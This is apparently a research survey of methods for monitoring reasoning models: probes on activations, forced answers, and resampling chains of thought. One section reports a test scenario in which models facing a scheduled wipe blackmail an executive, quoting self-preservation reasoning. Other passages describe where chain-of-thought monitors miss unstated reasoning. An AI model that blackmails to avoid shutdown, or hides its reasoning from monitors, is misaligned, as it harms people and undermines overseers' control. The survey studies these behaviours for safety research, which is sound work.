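The user's request is the most obvious context for a monitor of model responses to keep. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system that judged requests and responses separately with one that judged each response together with its request. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the first system and 2 in 226,000 to the second, about half the rate. The difference is uncertain because there were so few failures. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though the team doubts that this mattered much.

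### Adding a classification instruction after the input

Because of the causal mask, the activations on most tokens in a request reflect only part of it. A developer can append a short instruction, called a suffix, and apply the probe to the activation on the suffix's last token, which can reflect the whole request.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested what such a suffix should contain. The system stores what the model has computed for the user's message, runs the suffix, records the activation and then discards the suffix before the model answers, so the suffix doesn't change the answer.

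Each probe was trained to recognise malicious prompts and tested on a dataset left out of its training. The table gives the change in AUC, in percentage points, compared with no suffix. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
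| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

All four suffixes come after the whole input, so position alone cannot explain the results for Llama. Llama's gain came from the request to classify, even when the labels A and B had no stated meaning. The instruction may make the model gather information about the whole input, but David and Fomin leave the explanation open. Qwen gained little, perhaps because its probe already did well without a suffix.

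Naming the real classes mattered more at a strict threshold that flags only 1% of harmless prompts. A monitor in regular use would need a strict threshold like this. For Llama, the share of malicious prompts detected at this threshold rose by 19.6 points with "malicious or benign" and fell by 8.4 points with "A or B", though the size of the change varied widely between datasets.

Suffixes also helped probes that pool over all tokens, in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, pooling method and suffix. The wording of the suffix seems to matter less for these probes. With MultiMax pooling on one layer of Gemma, the suffix with the unrelated fact raised AUC from 90.8% to 95.3%, and the "malicious or benign" suffix raised it to 95.4%.

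The study covers complete, single-turn requests. To use a suffix while the model is writing, a system would have to add it, take a reading and discard it for each new score. Each reading would still cover only the text written so far.

### Forecasting an unsafe response from partial reasoning

A monitor can act during a model's chain of thought, before the model writes its final answer. To do so, it has to predict that answer, because the model may discuss a harmful request in its reasoning and then refuse it, or note that the request is illegal and then comply.

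Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied open reasoning models that had received no safety training after learning to reason. They gave the models harmful requests and trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence of reasoning. The probes predicted whether the final response would be safe (a refusal) or unsafe.

The main measure was F1 for detecting safe responses, which were the minority (up to 75% of the examples were unsafe). A monitor that labelled every response unsafe could therefore reach 75% accuracy but would have an F1 of zero.

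For s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 rose roughly linearly with the share of the reasoning it had covered, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The pattern was almost the same whether the reasoning was limited to 500 or 4,000 tokens.

The starting value of 50 suggests that the request itself provides much of the information. In a related test on the same model, guessing at random in the right proportions scored 27. Some requests may be more likely than others to get a refusal, whatever the model writes in its reasoning.

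Chan and colleagues also varied how far ahead the probe had to predict. When it had read at most five sentences, its F1 for a response 50 sentences later was between 35 and 40. When it had read 30 to 40 sentences, its F1 at the same distance was between 50 and 60. They trained a separate probe for each combination of sentences read and sentences remaining. Probes trained only on complete chains of thought did better on partial ones than these did.

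Chan and colleagues think this last result suggests that the model may largely settle on its response early. The complete chains may also have been better training data, because a label for the final response fits a finished chain more closely than it fits an early fragment. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the team notes that the activations could be correlated with the response without causing it.

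The model's activations predicted its response better than its written reasoning did. With complete chains of up to 500 tokens, the probe had an F1 of 69 on one set of requests, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text. But a system that stopped the model whenever the probe predicted an unsafe response would sometimes cut off reasoning that was about to end in a refusal. This would happen more often if the system acted early, when the predictions are least reliable.

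## Stopping a chain of thought early

A monitor can predict a model's answer from partial reasoning only if that reasoning already indicates the answer. Researchers can check whether it does by stopping the chain of thought partway and making the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after its full reasoning, the rest of the reasoning may have contributed nothing. In that case, a feature that became active only in the later sentences could not have produced the answer.

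### Forced answers

Lanham and colleagues used this method in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, to test whether models rely on the reasoning they write. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, apply it after every sentence:

1. Let the model write its whole chain of thought.
2. Cut the chain after sentence i.
3. Add the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer.
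4. Record the answer Aᵢ that the model gives.

A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The last change of answer comes at

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

Suppose a chain has six sentences of 20 tokens each, and the answers from A₀ to A₆ are B, B, C, B, D, D, D. Then t* = 3, because the answer changes for the last time between A₃ and A₄, when the model reads the fourth sentence. The remaining two sentences, or 40 tokens, leave it unchanged. The brief move to C and back is a transient flip.

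Because of the causal mask, the cut does not change any activation in the kept sentences, so a probe on them measures the original run. But the model computes the forced answer on the words added in step 3, which were not in the original run. The forced answer therefore measures how the model responds to a new text.

To conclude that the later reasoning did not produce the final answer, a researcher has to assume two things:

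- The forced answer reflects what the model had worked out by the cut, not the odd way of asking for it.
- The model would have kept that answer whatever it wrote next.

### Comparing probes, forced answers and a text monitor

The most detailed comparison comes from Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on multiple-choice questions with four options. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, the team tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

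- **Probe:** the team reads the answer from the model's activations on the text so far.
- **Forced answer:** the model has to choose a letter immediately.
- **Text monitor:** another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the same partial reasoning and names the answer it points to, or replies "N/A".

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three started out much less accurate and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing out deliberation after its answer can be predicted from its internal state. To measure this, they compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near zero in the table means the monitor improved at about the same pace as the other method.

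| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the two sets of questions is very sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and milder for GPT-OSS. The measure compares rates of improvement, so a method that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount would score zero.

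Part of the gap on MMLU arises because the monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Someone who could answer an easy recall question would often predict the model's answer before reading any reasoning. The gap therefore shows that the text had not yet revealed the answer, but an outsider might still have guessed it.

A linear probe on a single token predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers with 31.9% accuracy, averaged over positions, when chance was about 28%. An attention probe, which pools all the tokens so far, reached 88.0%. The team concluded that the model does not encode its answer at every token. So if a researcher finds no feature for the answer at one token partway through a chain, the information may still be present at other tokens.

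Boppana and colleagues trained the attention probe on prefixes of random length, so that it had to find the answer wherever it was available and could not depend on the closing sentences. (In Chan and colleagues' work on unsafe responses, by contrast, probes trained on complete chains did better on partial ones.) To rule out that the probe was solving the questions itself, Boppana's group also trained it on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28.2%. This is only weak evidence that it wasn't solving them, because no probe can learn from random labels how to predict answers to new questions.

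The team reused the probe trained on MMLU for GPQA, which might explain some of its lower accuracy there. But forced answers, which need no training, showed the same slow improvement.

A probe with well-calibrated confidence can also save computation by stopping the model once the answer seems settled. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, presumably at other thresholds.

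Some of the later text did not look performative. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. These chains contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or backtracks per step (marked by phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider"), compared with 0.045 in the others. But these moments did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence, and the results varied with the model, the questions and the size of the time window.

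### Effects of the forced-answer prompt

Models rarely stop reasoning in the middle of an argument, so a forced-answer prompt is unusual input. Boppana and colleagues saw signs of this in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probes did not. If forced answers depended only on how far the model had got, they should have become more accurate towards the end. The team suggests that the 14-billion-parameter version may have relied too heavily on the step it was working on when the reasoning was cut, and so gave a plausible answer rather than the one it favoured. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version, forced answers were much less accurate than the probes throughout, which the team attributes to the abrupt ending making the text off-policy.

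*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) measures how much the disruption itself matters. Its model, Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Stopping the model's reasoning halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The first figure may therefore reflect the disruption rather than the importance of the second half of the reasoning.

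Nearly all of these changes were from silence to speaking. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so disturbing the reasoning seems to push it towards this default. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning prevented some of the shift. Mendi and Bent attribute the 12.6-point difference between the two conditions to what the reasoning contained. From the 27.7% alone, a researcher could not tell how much was due to the missing content.

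A different problem arises when the text before the cut already contains an answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, studied this problem by corrupting part of a worked solution and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell. Researchers have read a large fall in such experiments as a sign that the corrupted steps do important computation. For Qwen 2.5-3B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the closing line that states the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The original experiment had mostly measured where the answer was written, which Garcia calls a format confound.

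Garcia also left the steps correct and changed only the closing line to state a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line in 63% of cases, and in 69% when it had written the solution itself. In another experiment, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when the answer came last, and in 2% when it came before the question. Larger models were misled less often, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%.

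A forced answer may have the same confound. If a chain of thought contains "so it might be 12" just before the cut, a small model may copy the 12 as its forced answer, even if it would have rejected 12 in the next sentence. Such copying might also cause some of the transient flips that Datta and colleagues observed, which averaged about two per multiple-choice question for Qwen3-4B.

### Available and committed answers

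Even if a model's answer is measured perfectly partway through its reasoning, the model may still change it. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code prints. It first favoured option B, which would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in B rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning turned to the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. If the team had stopped the chain just before that step, it would have found a clear answer that the model was about to abandon.

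If the early and final answers agree, the later reasoning may still have helped produce the final answer. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right immediately and 90% right after reasoning. The two answers must then agree on at least 70% of the questions, even if the model works out every answer from scratch while reasoning. Both answers are correct on those questions, so they match whether or not the early one caused the later one.

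The later reasoning could also serve as a check. It would leave a correct answer alone and change a wrong one, so on most easy questions it would appear to do nothing. The accuracy lost under early exit gives a rough idea of how often such a check matters, since it includes the corrections the model never got to make. Testing whether the model was committed to its answer on a particular question requires letting it continue from the cut many times and counting how often it ends with the same answer.

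### Why some studies find early answers and others do not

Datta and colleagues report that the forced answers of Qwen3-4B changed in only 32% of queries, averaged over four very different tasks. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. In the table, smoothing means counting a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences.

| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed, smoothed | Changes per query |
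|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 |

Choosing a tool required hardly any reasoning, which lowers the average. In mathematics, the answer changed in about four out of five queries. The 760 tokens also seem to exclude queries in which the answer never changed. By the team's definition, all the reasoning in such a query comes after the last change, yet for tool choice the average share of reasoning after the last change was only 41%.

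Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its reasoning on 200 GSM8K problems and asked for the answer. With only the question, 1.5% of the answers were correct. This rose to 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the complete reasoning. Of the problems each model eventually solved, Qwen 2.5-3B could answer only 3.5% correctly after the first step, and Qwen 2.5-7B could answer 4.1%. These models seem to need their written steps to reach the answer.

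The task probably explains much of the difference between these results. A model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question, but it has to work out the answer to a multi-step problem. The format of the answer matters too. With four options, a guess made before any reasoning has about one chance in four of matching the final answer, while a guess at a numerical answer almost never matches. The best evidence that the task matters comes from Boppana and colleagues, who applied the same methods to the same models and still found a large difference between MMLU and GPQA.

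Model size may also contribute. On the same MMLU questions, the probes' average accuracy rose from 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 73% for a 32-billion-parameter version and 88% for the full model. A larger model probably knows more of the answers in advance. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with size, but their models covered a narrower range, from 4 to 30 billion parameters.

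The studies also measure different things. Datta and colleagues check whether a forced answer changes later, whereas Garcia counts correct answers, so a model that settled early on a wrong number would count as early only in the first study. An answer that is missing after the first step can also arrive well before the end. On three harder sets of problems, including GPQA-Diamond, Datta and colleagues found that 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer.

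Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to stop the reasoning early. On Qwen3-4B, it saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. It was a linear probe on a single token, the kind that failed for Boppana and colleagues, but it only had to predict whether the current forced answer would match the final one, not identify the answer. That may be easier to predict from one token, though the models and tasks also differed.

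### How the exact cut changes the result

The place of the cut can matter even within a few sentences. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared nine models on seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into word probabilities to the vector at an earlier layer. This gives a probability p for the correct answer after each step of reasoning. They count the model as committed when p is above 0.3, and they check separately whether the text has stated the correct answer yet. From these they calculate two measures:

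agreement = steps where the two indicators match / all steps

timing gap = step where the text states the answer − step where p first passes 0.3

Suppose p is 0.10, 0.60, 0.61, 0.75 and 0.90 over five steps, and the text states the answer at step 4. The indicators disagree at steps 2 and 3, so the agreement is 60% and the timing gap is two steps. Across all the models and problems, the average agreement was 61.9%.

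Li and colleagues sort the mismatches into five overlapping categories:

| Category | Condition | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The indicators disagree and p changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | p changes sharply, but the text's status does not | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The indicators disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends without the text mentioning a correction | 5.2% |
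| Premature convergence | The timing gap is at least two steps | 1.4% |

In the example, step 2 counts as hidden reasoning if the jump was large enough. Step 3 is confabulated, and the whole chain shows premature convergence.

The team interprets confabulated steps as text written after the model has settled on its answer. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because the indicators also disagree when the text already contains the correct answer and p stays below 0.3. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from chains without premature convergence, so in most cases p had not passed the threshold two or more steps ahead of the text. Because p tracks the correct answer, the method cannot detect when a model settles early on a wrong one.

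To find out whether the steps in a category matter, Li and colleagues used paired truncation. They took chains in which only one category was prominent, cut each at a step from that category and forced an answer. They then cut the same chain one or two steps earlier or later and forced an answer again. The effect for one chain is

effect = correct when cut at the chosen step − correct when cut nearby

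where "correct" is 1 or 0, and the team averages the effects over all the chains. Comparing two cuts in one chain removes differences in difficulty between questions.

Across 2,088 chains with confabulated steps, cutting at one of those steps did slightly better than cutting nearby, with an average effect of +0.028. The effect was +0.080 on logic puzzles but about zero on competition mathematics and GPQA. Li and colleagues take the positive effects as evidence that the reasoning after the cut was padding. However, they chose the confabulated step in each chain where the correct answer was most probable, so a forced answer there would likely do well even if the later reasoning was useful.

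In a second experiment, the team kept the whole chain but replaced one step with text from another problem, so the model did not have to answer from shortened reasoning. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a nearby step lowered it by 0.020. This is better evidence that the model made little use of the confabulated steps, though the difference is small.

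The result for hidden reasoning depended on which side of the jump the team cut. In the main experiment, they cut just before p changed sharply. They later repeated it with the cut just after the jump, and 73 chains allowed both versions:

| Position of the cut | Average effect | Net difference in correct answers, out of 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | −0.027 | 2 fewer than the nearby cut |
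| After the jump | +0.137 | 10 more than the nearby cut |

The effect before the jump could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60), but the difference between the two positions is less likely to be (p = 0.027). Li and colleagues conclude that the jump completes the model's commitment and that the text after it is redundant.

The figures also fit a simpler account in which the step containing the jump is useful. Some cuts near the earlier position would remove that step and make the position look worse, while some near the later position would keep it and make that position look better. To show that the text after the jump is redundant, the team would need to compare the later cut with the complete chain. In either case, whether the cut appears harmful depends on which of the two positions is reported, so researchers need to repeat results from a single cut at neighbouring steps.

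### Probes at the end of the reasoning

Probes avoid the forced-answer prompt, but their results also depend on where in the reasoning they are placed. Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B would decide to speak. A classifier given only the words of the conversation had an AUC of 0.631, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes placed 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning were hardly better, scoring between 0.64 and 0.68. Probes at the end of the reasoning scored 0.976.

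Mendi and Bent take this to mean that the model forms its decision late. But by the end of the chain of thought, the model may have written something like "so I should stay silent". Attention can carry information from those words into the activation at the last token, so the probe may detect only what the model has just written.

A related test shows why this is a concern. The model's reasoning usually gives a reason for speaking, such as correcting a false claim. Mendi and Bent looked at 89 cases where this stated reason differed from the one in the dataset. Before the reasoning began, a probe for the reason matched the stated one in 26% of these cases and the dataset's in 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. At the end of the reasoning, the figures were 40% and 20%. The probe therefore matched the stated reason more often than the dataset's only after the model had written it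 down. The labels are rough, since two people who sorted the stated reasons into the same five types or "none" agreed on only 38% of them.

The comparison with the word-based classifier does not rule out this explanation, because the classifier was given only the conversation. A better comparison would also give it the reasoning up to the same token. Boppana and colleagues' text monitor does roughly this. Early in an MMLU chain, the probe could predict the answer when the monitor found no sign of it in the same text, so the probe was probably not just detecting a stated conclusion. Towards the end both methods succeeded, so the probe's accuracy there does not show that it detected anything beyond the text.

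The same caution applies to SAE features. A feature for deception that is active on the last token of a chain of thought may be responding to a sentence a few words earlier about misleading the user. To claim that the feature reveals an intention the model had not written down, a researcher needs to find it active before that sentence.

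## Resampling from a point inside a chain of thought

In resampling, researchers keep the chain of thought up to the cut and let the model continue normally many times, instead of forcing it to answer immediately. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the continuations differ, and the share that end in each answer indicates how much was still undecided at the cut. If 99 out of 100 continuations reach the same answer, that answer was effectively settled at the cut, which a single forced answer cannot show.

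*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced resampling at every token to find the tokens where outcomes diverge. Researchers studying reasoning models mostly resample at every sentence. All continuations from a given cut share the same prefix and, because of the causal mask, the same activations over that prefix. They differ only in the tokens sampled after the cut, so comparing them is much like running a randomised experiment on the next sentence.

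### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score a sentence S in a chain of thought as follows:

1. Cut the chain just before S and sample 100 continuations, each of which begins with some replacement sentence T.
2. Cut the chain just after S and sample another 100.
3. Drop the continuations from step 1 in which T means much the same as S.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

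For step 3, a small model turns each sentence into a vector. T counts as different if the cosine similarity between the two vectors is below 0.8, the median for such pairs in the data. The score, called counterfactual importance, is

importance(S) = D[p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that Cífka and Liutkus used for next-token predictions, here summed over final answers instead of tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Here is an invented example with two possible answers:

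| Continuations | Number | Answer "19" | Answer "20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After S | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After a replacement similar to S | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| After a different replacement | 60 | 18 | 42 |

The replacements that differ in meaning from S lead to "19" in 30% of cases, so the importance of S is 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2), or 0.58 with natural logarithms. Without step 3, the comparison would be between 50% and 80%, and the score would fall to 0.22, because 40 of the replacements restated S.

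The score has no sign, so 0.58 does not show which answer S favoured. It is also unreliable when the model nearly always writes something like S. Bogdan and colleagues warn of high variance when fewer than about ten replacements differ from S.

### A step that forced answers miss

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 the model suggests converting the number to decimal and working out the bits from there. It gets 419,430 in sentence 32 and 19 bits in sentence 41.

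When the team resampled, expected accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then jumped at sentence 13. The jump did not appear when the team forced the model to answer immediately, because after sentence 13 the model had a good plan but had not yet done the arithmetic needed to give the right answer.

Bogdan and colleagues make this objection to forced answers in general. A late step may be necessary for the answer and yet follow almost automatically from an earlier sentence. Forced answers then stay wrong until the late step, so the earlier sentence appears to have no effect. Resampling shows the earlier sentence's effect because the model continues reasoning and can carry out the late step. Forced answers therefore measure when the model can give the answer at once, while resampling measures when it becomes likely to reach it.

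The choice of method changed which kinds of sentence looked important. The team used ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each, averaging 144 sentences. Calculations had the largest effect when the team used forced answers. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked, scored highest on counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although calculations made up a third of all sentences. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave a similar ranking.

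The first model solved each of these problems between 25% and 75% of the time, and the team left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed. On the easy recall questions from the previous section, there might be few influential sentences of any kind.

### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence once may not remove its content. If the context makes a model likely to write "I should check the units", the model may write that three sentences later instead. The outcome then hardly changes, and the original sentence looks unimportant.

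Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this tendency, which they call resilience. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new continuation for the sentence that matches the original most closely. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from its position. The resilience score is the number of times the content comes back before a continuation omits it. If a plan disappears from sentence 10, returns at sentence 14 and again at sentence 19, and then does not return, its resilience is 2.

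Their revised score, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the content never returns:

importance++(S) = D[p(outcome | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(outcome | S)]

Suppose 80% of continuations after a certain plan end in a harmful action. Of 100 continuations that begin differently, 70 return to the plan, and 56 of those end in the harmful action, as do 6 of the other 30. Counterfactual importance compares the rate across all 100 continuations (62%) with 80% and gives 0.09. The revised score uses only the 30 that don't return to the plan, so it compares 20% with 80% and gives 0.83.

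The revised score also has a weakness, because it selects continuations by what happens after the cut. If the model decides against the harmful action for reasons unrelated to the plan, it is less likely to return to the plan. The plan's absence may then be a result of the decision as well as a cause, and the score would exaggerate the plan's influence.

### Self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

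Macar and colleagues applied both scores to a test in which a model manages a company's email. The messages reveal that an executive will wipe the model at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. The team tested four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

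Counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence. With the revised score, sentences that formed a plan scored higher than the others, while self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect, at about 0.001 to 0.003. A change from 50% to 53% in the probability of one of two possible outcomes gives 0.002. Self-preservation sentences were also the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are rationalisations rather than causes of the blackmail.

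The selection problem would, if anything, tend to raise these scores, so the low score for self-preservation is fairly convincing evidence about the effect of the sentences. It is much weaker evidence about motives, because the emails announcing the wipe stay in the prompt whichever sentences the team removes. If a self-preservation feature is active on those emails, it could push every continuation towards blackmail, with or without the sentence about survival. The team acknowledges that its measures do not use the model's internals and that the finding is not definitive.

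### Edited and resampled sentences

Many earlier experiments changed a chain of thought by inserting a sentence written by a researcher. Such text is off-policy because the model might never have written it at that point. Macar and colleagues compared these edits with on-policy ones. To make the on-policy edits, they sampled many next sentences from the model after the same prefix and kept those that expressed the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

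In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the final action. The resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The team also checked how the model reacted in the text just after the insertion. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
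|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the other three types, but it changed its plan at nearly the same rate for all four. In mathematics, it ignored resampled sentences most often. The advantage of on-policy text therefore depends on the task and on whether the measure is the next few words or the final action.

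The content of the sentences may also explain part of the advantage. A typical handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one resampled sentence, written directly after a speculative idea, was "However, that's speculative". The resampled sentence refers to a particular claim, whereas the handwritten one expresses more general doubt.

### Separating the text from the model's internal state

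Resampling measures the total effect of a piece of text given the prefix before it, including the effect of everything that text leads the model to write afterwards. It does not identify which feature mediated the effect, because replacing the text changes the activations of many features, both on the replacement's tokens and on all later ones.

Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the token probabilities in each later sentence changed. This isolates direct effects, but it blocks all the features on that sentence at once. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

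Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how much the text of a chain of thought can influence the answer without the original activations. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each chain after every sentence, appended the text before each cut to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

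The model gave the hinted answer more often when more of the old reasoning was kept. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains of thought.

Removing the hint changes the prefix of every reasoning token, so the model computes new activations for the same words. The experiment therefore captures only the influence that passed through the text. A hint can also affect the answer directly, through attention from the answer back to the prompt. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) describes how this could happen in a medical diagnosis. The model might need written steps to convert laboratory values, then take the patient's age into account in a single step without writing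 it down. In the paper's tests, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that required reasoning, and the models almost never mentioned this.

### Intervening on a feature at the same cut

A researcher could connect the two kinds of evidence by changing a feature at the point where she resamples. Take the sentence S from the first example, and suppose a feature for "try another method" is active on it. She would sample continuations under several conditions, here with invented results:

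| Sentence after the prefix | Intervention | Share answering "19" |
|---|---|---|
| S | None | 80% |
| A different sentence T | None | 30% |
| S | Remove the feature | 45% |
| S | Remove a random feature of similar strength | 78% |
| T | Add the feature | 60% |

Writing S instead of T adds 50 points, and removing the feature takes away 35 of them. Removing the random feature takes away only 2, so general disruption explains little of the 35-point drop. Adding the feature to T shows that the feature can produce much of the effect without the words of S. Attribution could supply a shortlist of features, but the researcher would have to sample new continuations for each one, since attribution keeps the original continuation fixed.

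She would also have to decide how long to keep the feature switched off, because the words of S remain in the text and the model can recover the same information from them later. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of persona features, found in a preliminary check that ablating a single feature rarely changed the associated behaviour, partly because the model had the same information at other tokens. This resembles resilience, except that activations, rather than new sentences, restore the content. Removing the feature at every later token would prevent its return, but would also remove any separate role it has there.

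No published study appears to have run this whole comparison with SAE features. The closest is *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), which studies sentences where a model proposes an answer. Three 32-billion-parameter models proposed answers about eight times per chain on average, but about 87% of chains contained only one distinct answer.

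To find a direction for confidence, the team asked the models to rate their confidence after each proposal, then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. They then took proposals that the model had followed with a word such as "Wait", either changed the wording or added the confidence direction at the last token, and sampled four continuations from each. The table gives the change, in per cent, in how often the reasoning ended within 128 tokens.

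| Intervention | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the proposal with a neutral one | +1.6 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Replace it with a confident one | +3.0 | +6.6 | +15.2 |
| Append a neutral proposal | +6.2 | +18.2 | +23.8 |
| Append a confident proposal | +15.9 | +27.3 | +44.2 |
| Add the confidence direction | +10.5 | +15.6 | +26.2 |

Appending a confident sentence had the largest effect, but much of that effect came from appending any proposal. Subtracting the effect of the neutral version leaves 9.7, 9.1 and 20.4. Steering along the confidence direction had a slightly larger effect than these remainders in Olmo 3 and a clearly larger one in the other two models, but this comparison has no matching control for steering. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes such a control in a related experiment, which tests whether steering along a probe's direction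 flips yes-or-no answers more often than steering along a random direction.

Cheng and colleagues point out that successful steering does not guarantee that a model naturally uses the direction to the same extent. In their measurements without intervention, the strength of the confidence direction at a proposal correlated with whether the model stopped there in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen 3 (0.64). The correlation was zero in R1-Distill-Qwen, even though steering had its largest effect in that model. It remains to be tested whether confident sentences that the model wrote itself lose their influence when the direction is removed from them.

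In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten continuations after every sentence and trained probes to predict, from the activation at the end of the sentence, how often a behaviour such as refusal would follow. The probes identified the more likely outcome in 64% to 91% of cases. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared, did much worse on earlier sentences. So a feature that detects refusal in finished text is a poor choice for explaining how a refusal came about.

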